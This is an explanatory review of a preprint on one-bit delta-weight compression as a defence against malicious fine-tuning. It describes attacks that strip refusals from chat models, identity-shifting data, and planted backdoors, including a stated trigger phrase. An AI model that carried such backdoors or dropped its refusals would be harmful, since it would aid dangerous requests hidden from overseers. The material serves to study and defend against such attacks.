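# Quantized delta weights as a protection against malicious fine-tuning: the work of Yule Liu, Zhen Sun, Xinlei He and Xinyi Huang

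## What is a delta weight, and how is it compressed to one bit?

*Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, a November 2024 preprint, reports that a technique for saving memory also undoes much of the harm a malicious customer can do by adapting a language model. The technique stores the adapted model as the original model plus a one-bit record of each change, with a modest reported loss of usefulness. In tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open chat model from Meta, it reduced measured harm by up to two-thirds when the attack targeted the model's refusals.

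Yule Liu, Zhen Sun and Xinlei He worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), and Xinyi Huang at Jinan University. Liu was Xinlei He's doctoral student, and Huang has published mostly on cryptography. The paper seems to have stayed a preprint. In March 2026, Huang's page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, listed no other version (the page is *Xinyi Huang 0001*). That page lists both the preprint of *PEFTGuard* and its 2025 publication at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *PEFTGuard* is a backdoor detector that the four wrote with others and posted in the same month as this paper. Xinlei He's page in the ACL Anthology, which collects papers from the main language-processing conferences, runs to late 2026 and has no published version either.

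### Fine-tuning as a service

A language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called weights, which are arranged in large matrices. Developers first set the weights by pre-training on a vast body of text, which produces a model that can continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Safety training then adjusts the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The result is the chat model that a company offers to the public, and the rest of this section starts from that model.

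Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of a narrower task. Many companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of its model on them and runs the result. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that uploaded data can break a model's safety training, even when the data are benign.

Malicious fine-tuning deliberately trains unwanted behaviour into a model. A customer might fine-tune a model on a hundred harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, so that it stops refusing. Or the customer might plant a backdoor, a behaviour meant to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In one of the preprint's tests, the trigger is "sesquipedalian symphony", and the model is trained to respond to it by starting its answer with a sentence saying that the answer has been watermarked.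 This behaviour is harmless, but the same method can train a model to answer dangerous questions only when the trigger is present, which hides the behaviour from anyone who doesn't know the phrase.

The attacker in the preprint is such a customer, who controls the training data and the training setup. The company holds the finished weights, compresses them and answers prompts from its own servers, so the attacker can use the fine-tuned model only in compressed form. The defence depends on this arrangement. A company that let customers download their fine-tuned weights, or sold an uncompressed version, would lose the protection.

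### From a fine-tuned model to one bit per weight

The delta weight is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the starting model's weights, entry by entry. It takes up as much space as the model itself, since fine-tuning may change every weight. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) aimed to shrink it to save memory and time. (This is James Liu of MIT; the first author of the safety preprint is Yule Liu.) They reasoned that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pre-training, so it probably adds less information, and a coarse record of it might be enough. Yule Liu's group studied how their algorithm affects an attack.

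The algorithm handles one weight matrix at a time. Write W_b for a matrix in the starting model and W_f for the same matrix after fine-tuning. Subtracting one from the other gives the delta weight, W_f − W_b. The algorithm then discards the size of every entry and keeps its sign, which needs a single bit: plus if the weight went up, minus if it went down. A weight that did not move at all also gets a minus, by convention. One further number for the whole matrix, the scale γ, stands in for all the discarded sizes. Adding the result back to the starting model gives the matrix that the company actually runs:

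W = W_b + γ · Sign(W_f − W_b)

Liu and colleagues first set the scale γ to the value that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the compressed delta and the true one. Because the signs already agree, each difference is the gap between γ and the size of one change. The mean of a set of values has the smallest total squared distance to them, so γ starts as the mean absolute change in the matrix.

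Take a toy matrix with four weights, which fine-tuning has changed by 0.004, −0.001, 0.0005 and −0.0025. The sizes add up to 0.008, so their mean is 0.002, and every change becomes either +0.002 or −0.002:

| True change | One-bit record | With a second one-bit record |
|---|---|---|
| +0.0040 | +0.0020 | +0.00325 |
| −0.0010 | −0.0020 | −0.00075 |
| +0.0005 | +0.0020 | +0.00075 |
| −0.0025 | −0.0020 | −0.00325 |

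All four changes keep their direction, but the largest has shrunk to half its size and the smallest has grown fourfold. The copy is rough, with squared errors of about a third of the squared changes. In the last column, the company treats the compressed model as a new starting point and runs the procedure again on what is left over, which lowers that fraction to about a twentieth. Liu and colleagues repeated this step to make the copy as precise as they liked, adding one bit per weight each time. A company can therefore choose how closely to reproduce the customer's training.

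The mean is only a starting value for γ, because two sets of weights can be close together and still behave differently. The algorithm then freezes the signs and adjusts only the scales, so that the compressed model's raw scores for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) match those of the fine-tuned model as closely as possible. Liu and colleagues used 800 snippets of generic web text, each 128 tokens long, and 200 training steps. This took roughly ten minutes even for a model with 70 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 22.7 before compression, 18.3 with the mean as its scale and 20.2 after the tuning.

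Performance is sensitive to the scale. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) describes an experiment that added varying amounts of noise to the mean before compression. Performance fell steeply even when the noise changed the mean only slightly.

The tuning step could undermine the protection, because it adjusts the scales to match the fine-tuned model's outputs even when a malicious customer has made that model harmful. The damage is presumably limited because the tuning uses ordinary web text and adjusts only one number per matrix, a few hundred in a model of this size. The procedure is the same whether or not the customer's training was harmful. If it weakens an attack more than it weakens honest training, the explanation must be either how the two kinds of training change the weights or how much of each change a model needs to behave differently.

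Liu and colleagues compressed only the linear layers inside the model's repeated processing blocks, which hold most of the weights. They left the input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers into token scores, at full precision. This version of the algorithm therefore preserves any changes that fine-tuning makes to those two layers.

### How this differs from quantizing the whole model

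Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. The usual kind, full-model quantization, applies this to all the weights of the fine-tuned model and doesn't use the starting model. Yule Liu's group compared one-bit delta compression with two full-model methods, int8 and GPTQ. Int8 stores weights in eight bits instead of sixteen. GPTQ typically uses three or four bits and rounds the weights so that each layer's outputs on sample inputs change as little as possible.

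Full-model quantization distorts the customer's small changes and keeps the large ones, whereas one-bit delta compression reduces the large ones to the average size. Suppose, for simplicity, that eight-bit storage rounds every weight in a matrix to the nearest 0.001. The change of 0.004 from the toy example is four steps, so it survives in full. The change of 0.0005 either vanishes or becomes 0.001, depending on the weight's original value. An attack that relies on a minority of large changes should therefore survive full-model quantization but be weakened by delta compression. This is at least consistent with the group's finding that int8 and GPTQ left the attacks almost untouched.

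The savings differ too. A company that serves N customized models of size M needs room for N × M. Ping, Wang and colleagues, in *Delta-CoMe*, give the corresponding sum for delta compression: one full starting model plus N small deltas. With one bit in place of sixteen, that comes to (1 + N/16) × M. Real deltas are somewhat larger, because of the uncompressed layers. Liu and colleagues measured 13.48 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B and 1.24 gigabytes for one of its compressed deltas, from which the following totals follow (the int8 column simply assumes half the original size):

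| Customized versions | Separate full copies | Separate int8 copies | Shared starting model and one-bit deltas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 GB | 6.7 GB | 14.7 GB |
| 2 | 27.0 GB | 13.5 GB | 16.0 GB |
| 10 | 134.8 GB | 67.4 GB | 25.9 GB |
| 100 | 1,348 GB | 674 GB | 137.5 GB |

For a single customer, delta compression wastes memory, since the company has to keep both the whole starting model and the delta. It uses less memory than int8 only from the third customer onwards. With a hundred customers it uses far less, provided that all their models come from the same starting model. The server can also save time by running the starting model's part of the computation once for a whole batch of customers and then adding each customer's own part. Liu and colleagues found that this slowed responses slightly when few customers sent requests at once, but with sixteen or more it cut the delay per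 user more than tenfold compared with running separate copies.

So a company gets the protection without extra work only if it already has a reason to store its models this way. Researchers are still improving the method, partly to handle heavier training. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *D-QRELO* that existing versions fail on models fine-tuned with very large datasets, which produce larger and more varied changes to the weights.

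A company can also get small deltas with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains only a compact set of extra numbers, leaving little to compress afterwards. Yule Liu and his coauthors cite earlier work in which malicious fine-tuning with methods of this kind damaged a model's safety about as badly as full fine-tuning did, so a small delta is not protective in itself. LoRA training can fit the attack to the few numbers available, while one-bit compression happens after training and alters changes that the attacker chose for the uncompressed model.

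### Why the starting model has to be safe already

The safety claim depends on the term W_b in the formula. Yule Liu's group started with models that already had instruction or safety training, namely the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. Whatever refusals these models had were in W_b or in their standard prompts, and the delta held only what the simulated customer had added. Setting γ to zero would remove all of the customer's training and bring back the starting model, including its refusals. One-bit compression doesn't go that far. By design, it can only let more of the starting model's behaviour show through, so it cannot make a model safer than the starting model.

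The original BitDelta experiments instead started from plain pre-trained models: Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B v0.1 and MPT-7B. Llama 2 7B Chat was one of the fine-tuned models, so the delta reduced to one bit included Meta's safety training.

The safety training seems to have survived compression rather well. Ping and colleagues tested the same pair of models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The pre-trained model scored 41.7, the chat model 59.5, and the chat model with a one-bit delta 59.3. This evidence is indirect, because picking the right answer in a quiz is not the same as refusing a dangerous request. It still counts against the idea that one-bit compression removes whatever fine-tuning has taught. By this measure, the algorithm preserved nearly all of a company's own safety training, although it weakened malicious training in another experiment.

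A company's choice of starting model is therefore a safety decision. If it measured every customer's delta from the pre-trained model, as in the original experiments, the delta would contain both the safety training and the customer's attack, compressed with the same scale, and the preprint's results would be of little use in predicting the outcome. If it measured the delta from the chat model, the safety training would not be compressed. Even then, the method would restore no more safety than the chat model had to begin with. Much of Mistral 7B Instruct's caution comes from a system prompt, a fixed instruction placed before every conversation, and the model answered many harmful requests before anyone had attacked it.

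## How much does the compression reduce the harm of malicious fine-tuning?

On the two Llama 2 chat models, one-bit delta compression removed most of the harm that malicious fine-tuning had added, and in several tests nearly all of it. It protected Mistral 7B Instruct much less. After every attack on that model's refusals, the compressed model's answers still averaged above 3 on a scale where 5 is the most harmful. The results for Qwen2 7B Instruct are harder to interpret because some of the attacks had hardly changed the model before compression.

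### The attacks and the scoring

Yule Liu's group fine-tuned all the weights of each model and then tested four versions of it: uncompressed, with a one-bit delta, fully quantized with int8, and fully quantized with GPTQ. The int8 and GPTQ versions are controls. If any loss of precision were enough to undo an attack, they should undo it too.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) devised three of the four attacks in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The simplest trains the model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Yule Liu's group took these from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and trained for three passes over the data. The identity-shifting attack needs only ten examples, none of them harmful, which train the model to act as an agent that obeys every instruction. A company that screens uploads for dangerous content would probably let these examples through,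 since none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged their version.

Yule Liu's group measured the harm by giving each model 100 harmful requests under two system prompts. The plain prompt told the model to carry out users' instructions, and the obedient-agent prompt came from the identity-shifting attack.

The other two attacks plant backdoors. For the harmful backdoor, the group trained on 100 harmful requests with a trigger phrase and compliant answers, mixed with 100 that had safe answers and no trigger. For the marker backdoor, which produces the harmless watermark sentence described earlier, the group used 200 ordinary instructions, half with the trigger. It tested both backdoors on 100 new requests, with and without the trigger.

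GPT-4 graded the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, a method also taken from Qi and colleagues. In their rubric, a 1 means the model declined or steered the conversation somewhere safe, and a 5 means it did exactly what the user wanted. The group reported the mean score and the attack success rate. An answer counted as a success if it scored above 3 for the attacks on refusals, or 3 or higher for the harmful backdoor. The marker backdoor didn't require a judge, because the group only had to check whether the answer began with the marker sentence.

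Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, because Qi and colleagues counted only scores of 5 as successes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied two cut-offs to the same set of 1-to-5 judgments. The success rate was 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

The judge has a known bias towards scoring useless replies as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Qi's grading prompt with GPT-4o as the judge. For 99.3% of harmful requests, the judge scored all four harmful sample answers above a refusal. But it also gave an average of 4.66 to replies that merely repeated the request, and a 5 to empty promises to help. This bias makes the good results for compression more credible, because if compression had only broken the models, the judge would probably have scored their irrelevant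 or empty text as harmful. A mean close to 1 therefore suggests that the compressed model was refusing.

### Attacks on refusals

The table gives mean harmfulness scores, with success rates in brackets. Some of these pairs contradict each other, a problem taken up below.

| Model and test prompt | Starting model | After 100 harmful examples | The same, one-bit delta | After identity shifting | The same, one-bit delta |
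|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 1.10 (0%) | 3.34 (24%) | 1.13 (2%) | 2.64 (13%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| Llama 2 7B, obedient agent | 1.01 (0%) | 3.86 (27%) | 1.50 (3%) | 2.19 (22%) | 1.02 (0%) |
| Llama 2 13B, plain | 1.01 (0%) | 3.69 (26%) | 1.46 (7%) | 3.06 (17%) | 1.40 (3%) |
| Llama 2 13B, obedient agent | 1.03 (0%) | 3.68 (27%) | 2.12 (14%) | 2.35 (29%) | 1.12 (2%) |
| Mistral 7B, plain | 2.87 (37%) | 4.68 (93%) | 4.20 (69%) | 4.84 (45%) | 4.54 (34%) |
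| Mistral 7B, obedient agent | 3.29 (60%) | 4.69 (95%) | 4.18 (33%) | 3.33 (48%) | 3.24 (39%) |
| Qwen2 7B, plain | 1.88 (27%) | 1.95 (24%) | 1.92 (25%) | 1.81 (22%) | 1.85 (22%) |
| Qwen2 7B, obedient agent | 1.39 (9%) | 2.93 (16%) | 1.33 (3%) | 1.55 (14%) | 1.59 (16%) |

For Llama 2 7B Chat, compression returned three of the four scores to about their levels before the attack. The 13B model recovered a little less. In its worst case, after the 100-example attack and with the obedient-agent prompt, compression lowered the score from 3.68 to 2.12, and about half of the attacks that had succeeded before compression still did. The fine-tuning attacks were fairly mild, since Qi and colleagues' own 100-example attack had raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score to 4.54.

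The preprint's headline figure for these tests, a reduction of up to 66.17%, is the fall from 3.34 to 1.13 as a share of 3.34. This percentage understates the result, because no answer can score below 1, so a mean of 3.34 can fall by at most 70%. The attack had added 2.24 points to the starting model's score, and compression removed 2.21 of them. The headline figure of 64.46% for the harmful backdoor is limited in the same way. The 90.53% for the marker backdoor is not, because it is the relative fall in a success rate, which can reach zero. The three percentages are therefore not evidence that compression works better against markers than against harm.

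On Mistral, the 100-example attack raised the score from 3.29 to 4.69 with the obedient-agent prompt, and compression lowered it only to 4.18. In the three tests where an attack clearly worked on this model, compression removed 15% to 36% of the added harm. Yule Liu's group attributed this to Mistral's reliance on a system prompt, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. That doesn't really explain why so much of the added harm survives compression.

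In three of the four Qwen2 tests, the attacks changed the score by less than 0.2 points, and one of them lowered it. Compression had almost no harm to reduce in these tests and made no real difference. In the fourth test, the attack worked, and compression lowered the score from 2.93 to 1.33, slightly below the starting model's.

Quantizing the full model had almost no effect on the attacks. Across the attacks on refusals and both backdoors, neither int8 nor GPTQ changed a mean score by more than 0.08 or a success rate by more than four percentage points. Scores that changed under GPTQ usually rose. Lower precision alone therefore does not undo an attack, at least not at the precision these two methods keep.

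The group also varied the number of harmful examples used to fine-tune Llama 2 13B Chat. As the number rose from 30 to 50 to 100, the uncompressed model's score climbed towards 4, while the compressed model's reportedly stayed under 2. The 2.12 in the table is an exception, so this comparison may have left out the obedient-agent prompt. A similar test of the harmful backdoor, with 50, 100 and 150 triggered examples, showed the same pattern. These results are encouraging, but a determined attacker could easily collect more than 150 examples.

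### Backdoors

The next table shows success rates before and after one-bit compression, following the longest training in each experiment. The longest training was five passes over the data for the harmful backdoor and three for the marker backdoor, except on Qwen2, where the marker backdoor also had five.

| Model | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, no trigger | Marker, with trigger | Marker, no trigger |
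|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 95% → 9% | 54% → 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% → 1% | 5% → 0% | 62% → 13% | 39% → 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% → 64% | 53% → 44% | 83% → 34% | 60% → 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% → 16% | 84% → 20% | 32% → 0% | 17% → 0% |

The preprint's best evidence comes from the harmful backdoor on the Llama models. Before compression, the models mostly refused until the trigger appeared, as the attacker intended. Compression removed the backdoor almost completely. On the 7B model, the mean score with the trigger fell from 2.87 to 1.02. Training for five passes over the data instead of one raised the success rate on the uncompressed 7B model from 5% to 47%, but the rate on the compressed model stayed at zero.

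On Mistral, compression barely weakened the fully trained harmful backdoor. After a single training pass, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 34%, but this advantage disappeared with further training.

Several of these backdoors weren't really backdoors, because the trained behaviour often appeared without the trigger. Qwen2 complied with harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it, so the training had broken its refusals. By contrast, when Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor of this kind in GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 63.3% of requests with the trigger and only 4.2% without. Llama 2 7B Chat also put the marker sentence at the start of 54% of the answers where it didn't belong. Yule Liu's group suggested that the marker is easier to learn than harmful compliance, which would explain why it spread so widely. For Qwen2, then, the harmful-backdoor results show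 that compression can restore broken refusals (success fell to about 20%, roughly the level of the starting model), but not that it can remove a hidden behaviour.

Before compression, Mistral included the marker sentence in 83% of answers with the trigger and 60% without it. Afterwards, the sentence appeared in 34% with the trigger and 54% without it. Compression had damaged the link to the trigger, but the model still often produced the sentence. Mistral's reliance on a safety prompt can't explain this, because the marker has nothing to do with refusals. More of the fine-tuning, whatever its kind, seems to have survived compression in Mistral than in the other models. The group guessed that models differ in their initial weights, and therefore in how fine-tuning and compression change them.

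The marker results also raise a doubt about the whole defence. A paying customer might well want to train a model to always open with a set phrase, but compression removed most of the effect of that training on three of the four models.

### The refusal scores and success rates don't add up

Some of the mean scores for the attacks on refusals are arithmetically impossible, given the success rates beside them. Take Llama 2 7B Chat after the 100-example attack, with the obedient-agent prompt. The success rate is 27%, so 27 of the 100 answers scored above 3. Suppose that all 27 got a 5, and that the other 73 got a 3, the highest score that still counts as a failure. The mean would then be

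(27 × 5 + 73 × 3) / 100 = 3.54

but the reported mean is 3.86. In general, a success rate of p allows a mean of at most 3 + 2p. For Mistral after identity shifting, with the plain prompt, a rate of 45% allows at most 3.90, and the reported mean is 4.84.

Counting the int8 and GPTQ versions, 14 of the 72 pairs of mean and success rate break this limit. A different cut-off wouldn't fix this, because even if the group had counted only 5s as successes, a 45% success rate would allow a mean of at most 4.45. The two columns may come from different sets of answers, or the group may have calculated the success rates by some other rule.

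The conclusion about the Llama models still holds, because all of their one-bit results pass the check and only results from before compression fail it. If the success rate of 27% is right, the mean before compression was at most 3.54, and the fall to 1.50 is still large. If the mean of 3.86 is right, at least 43% of the attacks succeeded before compression, and compression reduced the harm even more than the reported success rates suggest. The headline pair, a mean of 3.34 and a success rate of 24%, is barely possible. The 76 failed answers would have to average at least 2.8, so very few could be flat refusals, and the true success rate was probably higher.

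The mismatch matters more for Mistral. With the obedient-agent prompt, the reported success rate of the 100-example attack falls from 95% to 33% after compression, but the mean score after compression is 4.18, which is possible only if at least 59% of the answers were successes. Unless the mean is wrong, compression protected Mistral much less than the reported drop suggests.

The harmful-backdoor results do not have this problem, because all 96 pairs of mean score and success rate are possible under the stated cut-off of 3 or more. Many of the pairs are what one would expect if the judge gave mostly 1s and 5s. These results deserve more trust than those for the attacks on refusals, although the preprint puts the refusal results first.

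### Small tests and single runs

With 100 requests per test, a measured success rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 33%. Sampling error could easily explain the change from 66% to 64% on Mistral, but the big drops on the Llama models are far too large for that.

The group reported no repeat runs, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance details of training. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%.

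A lucky seed can't explain the Llama results by itself, because the compressed and uncompressed versions came from the same fine-tuned model. Grading noise also seems small, since the int8 versions should behave almost exactly like the uncompressed ones and always scored within 0.03 of them. But we can't tell from single runs how much the protection would vary between customers' attacks. This matters most for middling results, such as the 2.12 on Llama 2 13B Chat, because another training run might have left the model noticeably safer or more harmful.

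The group drew new requests to test the harmful backdoor, but didn't say whether it did the same for the attacks on refusals. If some of the test requests for those attacks were also in the training data, the uncompressed model could have repeated memorized answers. Compression might degrade memorized answers more easily than a general willingness to comply, which would make the protection look better than it is.

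## What useful learning is lost, and why might refusals survive?

One-bit delta compression weakens the effects of benign fine-tuning as well as malicious fine-tuning. On the two Llama 2 chat models, it removed most of the harm that the attacks had added. With one exception, it also removed between a third and three quarters of the improvement in trivia accuracy from fine-tuning.

There are two possible explanations for the gap. Compression may remove harmful learning in particular, because harmful training changes the weights in a way that a one-bit record captures badly. Or it may move the model back towards its original state whatever the customer taught it, with refusals returning early in that process. If the second explanation is right, a company that uses compression to make models safer also loses some of its customers' useful training.

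### What happened to trivia accuracy

Yule Liu's group measured usefulness with TriviaQA, a public dataset with more than 650,000 entries, each with a trivia question, its answer and a supporting text. Each model could write at most 32 tokens per answer. The group fine-tuned the models on 2,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, on the two harmful datasets and, in a separate test, on TriviaQA itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the TriviaQA rows show the result after three passes over the data.

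| Model and training data | Starting model | Fine-tuned | One-bit delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 48.2 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful backdoor | 48.2 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 48.2 | 55.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 54.3 | 66.5 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, 100 harmful examples | 54.3 | 45.4 | 41.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, harmful backdoor | 54.3 | 68.3 | 59.4 |
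| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 54.3 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 54.1 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 54.1 | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, Alpaca | 63.9 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, TriviaQA | 63.9 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

The preprint describes the first row as a drop of 9.86%, which is the 6.3-point fall divided by the fine-tuned model's score of 63.9 before compression. But the model scored 48.2 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added 15.7 points and compression removed 6.3 of them, or 40%. Li and colleagues use this kind of measure in *D-QRELO*, dividing the compressed model's gain over the starting model by the uncompressed model's gain.

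Llama 2 13B Chat lost about three quarters of what it had gained from training on TriviaQA. The group attributed this loss to numerical instability. Some of the compressed model's token scores grew too large for the number format, and the step that turns scores into probabilities failed. If so, the loss is a software fault that a wider number format should repair, but the group left that fix for future work. The same fault could also have garbled some of the 13B model's answers to harmful requests, which would make its safety results harder to trust.

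The exception is Llama 2 7B Chat after training on TriviaQA, where compression raised accuracy from 55.7% to 61.3%, moving it further from the starting model's score. General reversion toward the starting model can still produce this result if accuracy peaked partway through the change from the starting model to the fine-tuned one. That seems plausible, since the same model reached 63.9% after training on Alpaca, which is not a trivia dataset.

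That comparison also shows that trivia accuracy is a weak test. The harmful-backdoor data raised the 7B model's score by 16 points, twice as much as the TriviaQA data did, and 200 answers to harmful requests can't have taught it much trivia. The group suggested that simple examples avoid adding unfamiliar knowledge, which might lead the model to invent facts. That could explain why accuracy didn't fall, but it hardly explains a 16-point rise. Without the transcripts I can only guess, but a likely cause is that the model learned to answer directly, which helps when a 32-token limit cuts off wordy replies.

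A customer is more likely to want a house style, a classification scheme or code that uses an in-house library, and the group tested none of these. On Mistral and Qwen2, fine-tuning added almost nothing to trivia accuracy, so compression had little learning to remove. James Liu and colleagues had warned in the BitDelta paper that when the starting model already does well on a test, a good score after compression may be due to the starting model. The small drops on Mistral and Qwen2 are therefore weak evidence that customers' models would keep what they learned from fine-tuning.

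### Comparing like with like

The same measure for harm is the fall in the harmfulness score after compression divided by the rise the attack caused. The marker backdoor figures in the table below are based on the assumption that the starting model never produced the marker sentence.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Share removed, Llama 2 7B | Share removed, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from 100 harmful examples, plain prompt | 99% | 83% |
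| Harm from 100 harmful examples, obedient-agent prompt | 83% | 59% |
| Marker sentence, with trigger | 91% | 79% |
| Trivia gain from Alpaca | 40% | 54% |
| Trivia gain from harmful-backdoor data | 32% | 64% |
| Trivia gain from TriviaQA | none (it grew by 75%) | 74% |

On the 7B model, compression clearly removed more of the harm than of the trivia gain. On the 13B model the ranges overlap, so the evidence for a difference comes mainly from the 7B model.

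The most telling comparison comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, which became both more harmful and better at trivia after training on the 100 harmful examples. Compression removed 99% of the added harm under the plain prompt, but only 38% of the trivia gain. Both effects came from the same data and, presumably, the same delta, so a difference between datasets can't explain the gap, and some kinds of learning seem more fragile under compression than others.

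However, harmless learning can be fragile too. The marker sentence was harmless, and compression removed 91% of it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that harmful learning is a separate kind. It treats harmful fine-tuning and the benign fine-tuning that damages safety as teaching the same shift from refusing to complying, through different data. If that is right, compression would also weaken honest training that teaches a model to refuse less, such as a hospital's attempt to stop a model declining ordinary questions about drug doses.

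Mistral fits neither explanation well. Compression left most of the harm in place. Alpaca training lowered trivia accuracy from 54.1% to 50.6%, and compression moved it further from the starting value, to 49.6%, so compression can also do some damage itself.

### How a general pull could favour refusals

The compression formula does contain a general pull. Let Δ stand for the n true changes in a matrix and γ for their mean size, which is the scale before tuning. The compressed delta then consists of a shortened copy of the true change, k · Δ, plus a rounding error at right angles to it, where

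k = nγ² / ΣΔ²

For the toy matrix with four weights, k is 0.000016 / 0.0000235, or 0.68. If the changes follow a bell curve, k is 2/π, about 0.64. Compression therefore shrinks the weight changes from the customer's training by roughly a third and adds noise. This calculation doesn't depend on the training's purpose.

How much compression loses depends on the shape of the delta. If every weight moves by the same amount, k is 1 and compression loses nothing. If only a tenth of the weights move, all by the same amount, k is 0.1, because a single bit can't record "no change". Li and colleagues note that small training sets often produce sparse deltas like this. Yule Liu's group did not report the shape of its deltas, but the attacks used between 10 and 200 examples, so sparsity could explain why compression weakened them so much and also removed the marker sentence. Sparsity can't explain why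 the trivia gain survived better than the harm within one model.

A theoretical result offers a reason why the same retreat might affect safety more. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that the starting model is already at its best on safe behaviour. Like a walker stepping off a flat summit, the model loses almost nothing with the first small change, and the loss then grows with the square of the distance:

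loss of safety ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers respond to a change in each direction. If compression keeps 64% of the change, 0.64², or 41%, of the loss remains, so compression has undone 59% of the damage.

A customer's task is different, because the starting model still has room to improve on it. Early gains should grow roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, so keeping 64% of the change would keep about 64% of the gain. On these assumptions, shrinking the change regardless of its content would remove 59% of the harm and 36% of the useful learning. The 36% is close to the losses of 32% to 40% on Llama 2 7B Chat, though this may be a coincidence, since trivia accuracy need not change in proportion to the weights.

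The predicted 59% is well below the 83% to 99% that compression removed on that model, and it refers to the probabilities of safe answers rather than to GPT-4's scores. A threshold effect could explain the gap. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on its first few tokens, so a modest change in their probabilities can switch many answers from compliance to refusal at once. The marker sentence also depended on the opening tokens. Springer and colleagues cite studies in which safety held for several training steps and then failed abruptly, as one would expect with a threshold.

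### What more bits restore

Yule Liu's group also varied the precision of the delta from one to eight bits, using Llama 2 13B Chat because it had lost the most trivia accuracy. Accuracy recovered as the number of bits rose. With two or three bits, it nearly matched that of the uncompressed model, and the attacks succeeded only slightly more often than with one bit. The group concluded that a company can choose the balance between safety and usefulness by setting the number of bits.

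A smooth general pull does not easily explain this result. For changes that follow a bell curve, a second bit raises the share of the true change that survives from 64% to 81%, so much of the harm should return too. Selective removal or a sharp cut-off would fit better. But if the numerical fault, overflowing scores, caused the loss of accuracy, the second bit may have restored accuracy simply by stopping the overflow, and the recovery would then be weak evidence about learning.

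James Liu and colleagues found no such recovery in their own test, because there was almost nothing to recover. They tested Vicuna 7B, a chat model made from Llama 2 7B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The starting model scored 38.96 and Vicuna scored 50.36. With a one-bit delta, Vicuna scored 49.97, which kept 97% of the gain, and with eight bits it scored 50.15.

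An eight-bit delta is a nearly exact copy of the unquantized delta, so it should restore nearly all of the attack. If there is a useful range, it is two or three bits, which the group tested on only one model.

### What the heatmaps show

To find out why refusals returned, the group used LogitLens, which shows the words that would score highest if a model's computation stopped at an earlier layer. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into scores for the next token. LogitLens applies the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer.

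The group ran the harmful requests through three versions of the model: the starting model, the model after the 100-example attack, and the attacked model with a one-bit delta. It looked at the last token of each prompt and, for layers 16 to 23, counted which five tokens appeared most consistently across the whole set. It drew the counts as a heatmap.

In the starting model, refusal words such as "Sorry" and "No" became more common in the deeper layers. After the attack they appeared less often, and from layer 20 onwards the model no longer favoured the same few tokens across requests. The compressed model's heatmap looked much like the starting model's. With the harmful backdoor, refusal words became less common when the trigger was present, and compression restored them. Without the trigger, the compressed and uncompressed models looked similar, as expected if the backdoor was dormant.

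The group interpreted this using earlier work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. According to that work, early layers detect that a request is unethical and middle layers connect this judgment to words of refusal. Malicious fine-tuning would then break the connection, and compression would restore it.

The heatmaps show where in the model the change occurs, but they fit both explanations. A model that refuses again has to produce refusal words at some stage of its processing, whether compression removed only the harmful learning or a third of everything learned in fine-tuning. There is no heatmap for useful training to compare them with. If one showed that the compressed model kept the pattern of a customer's harmless task while losing that of the attack, it would favour selective removal. The group's own wording is closer to general reversion. It wrote that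 quantization reduces the information absorbed in fine-tuning, and elsewhere that some useful knowledge is lost with the malicious part.

### Code, mathematics and larger training sets

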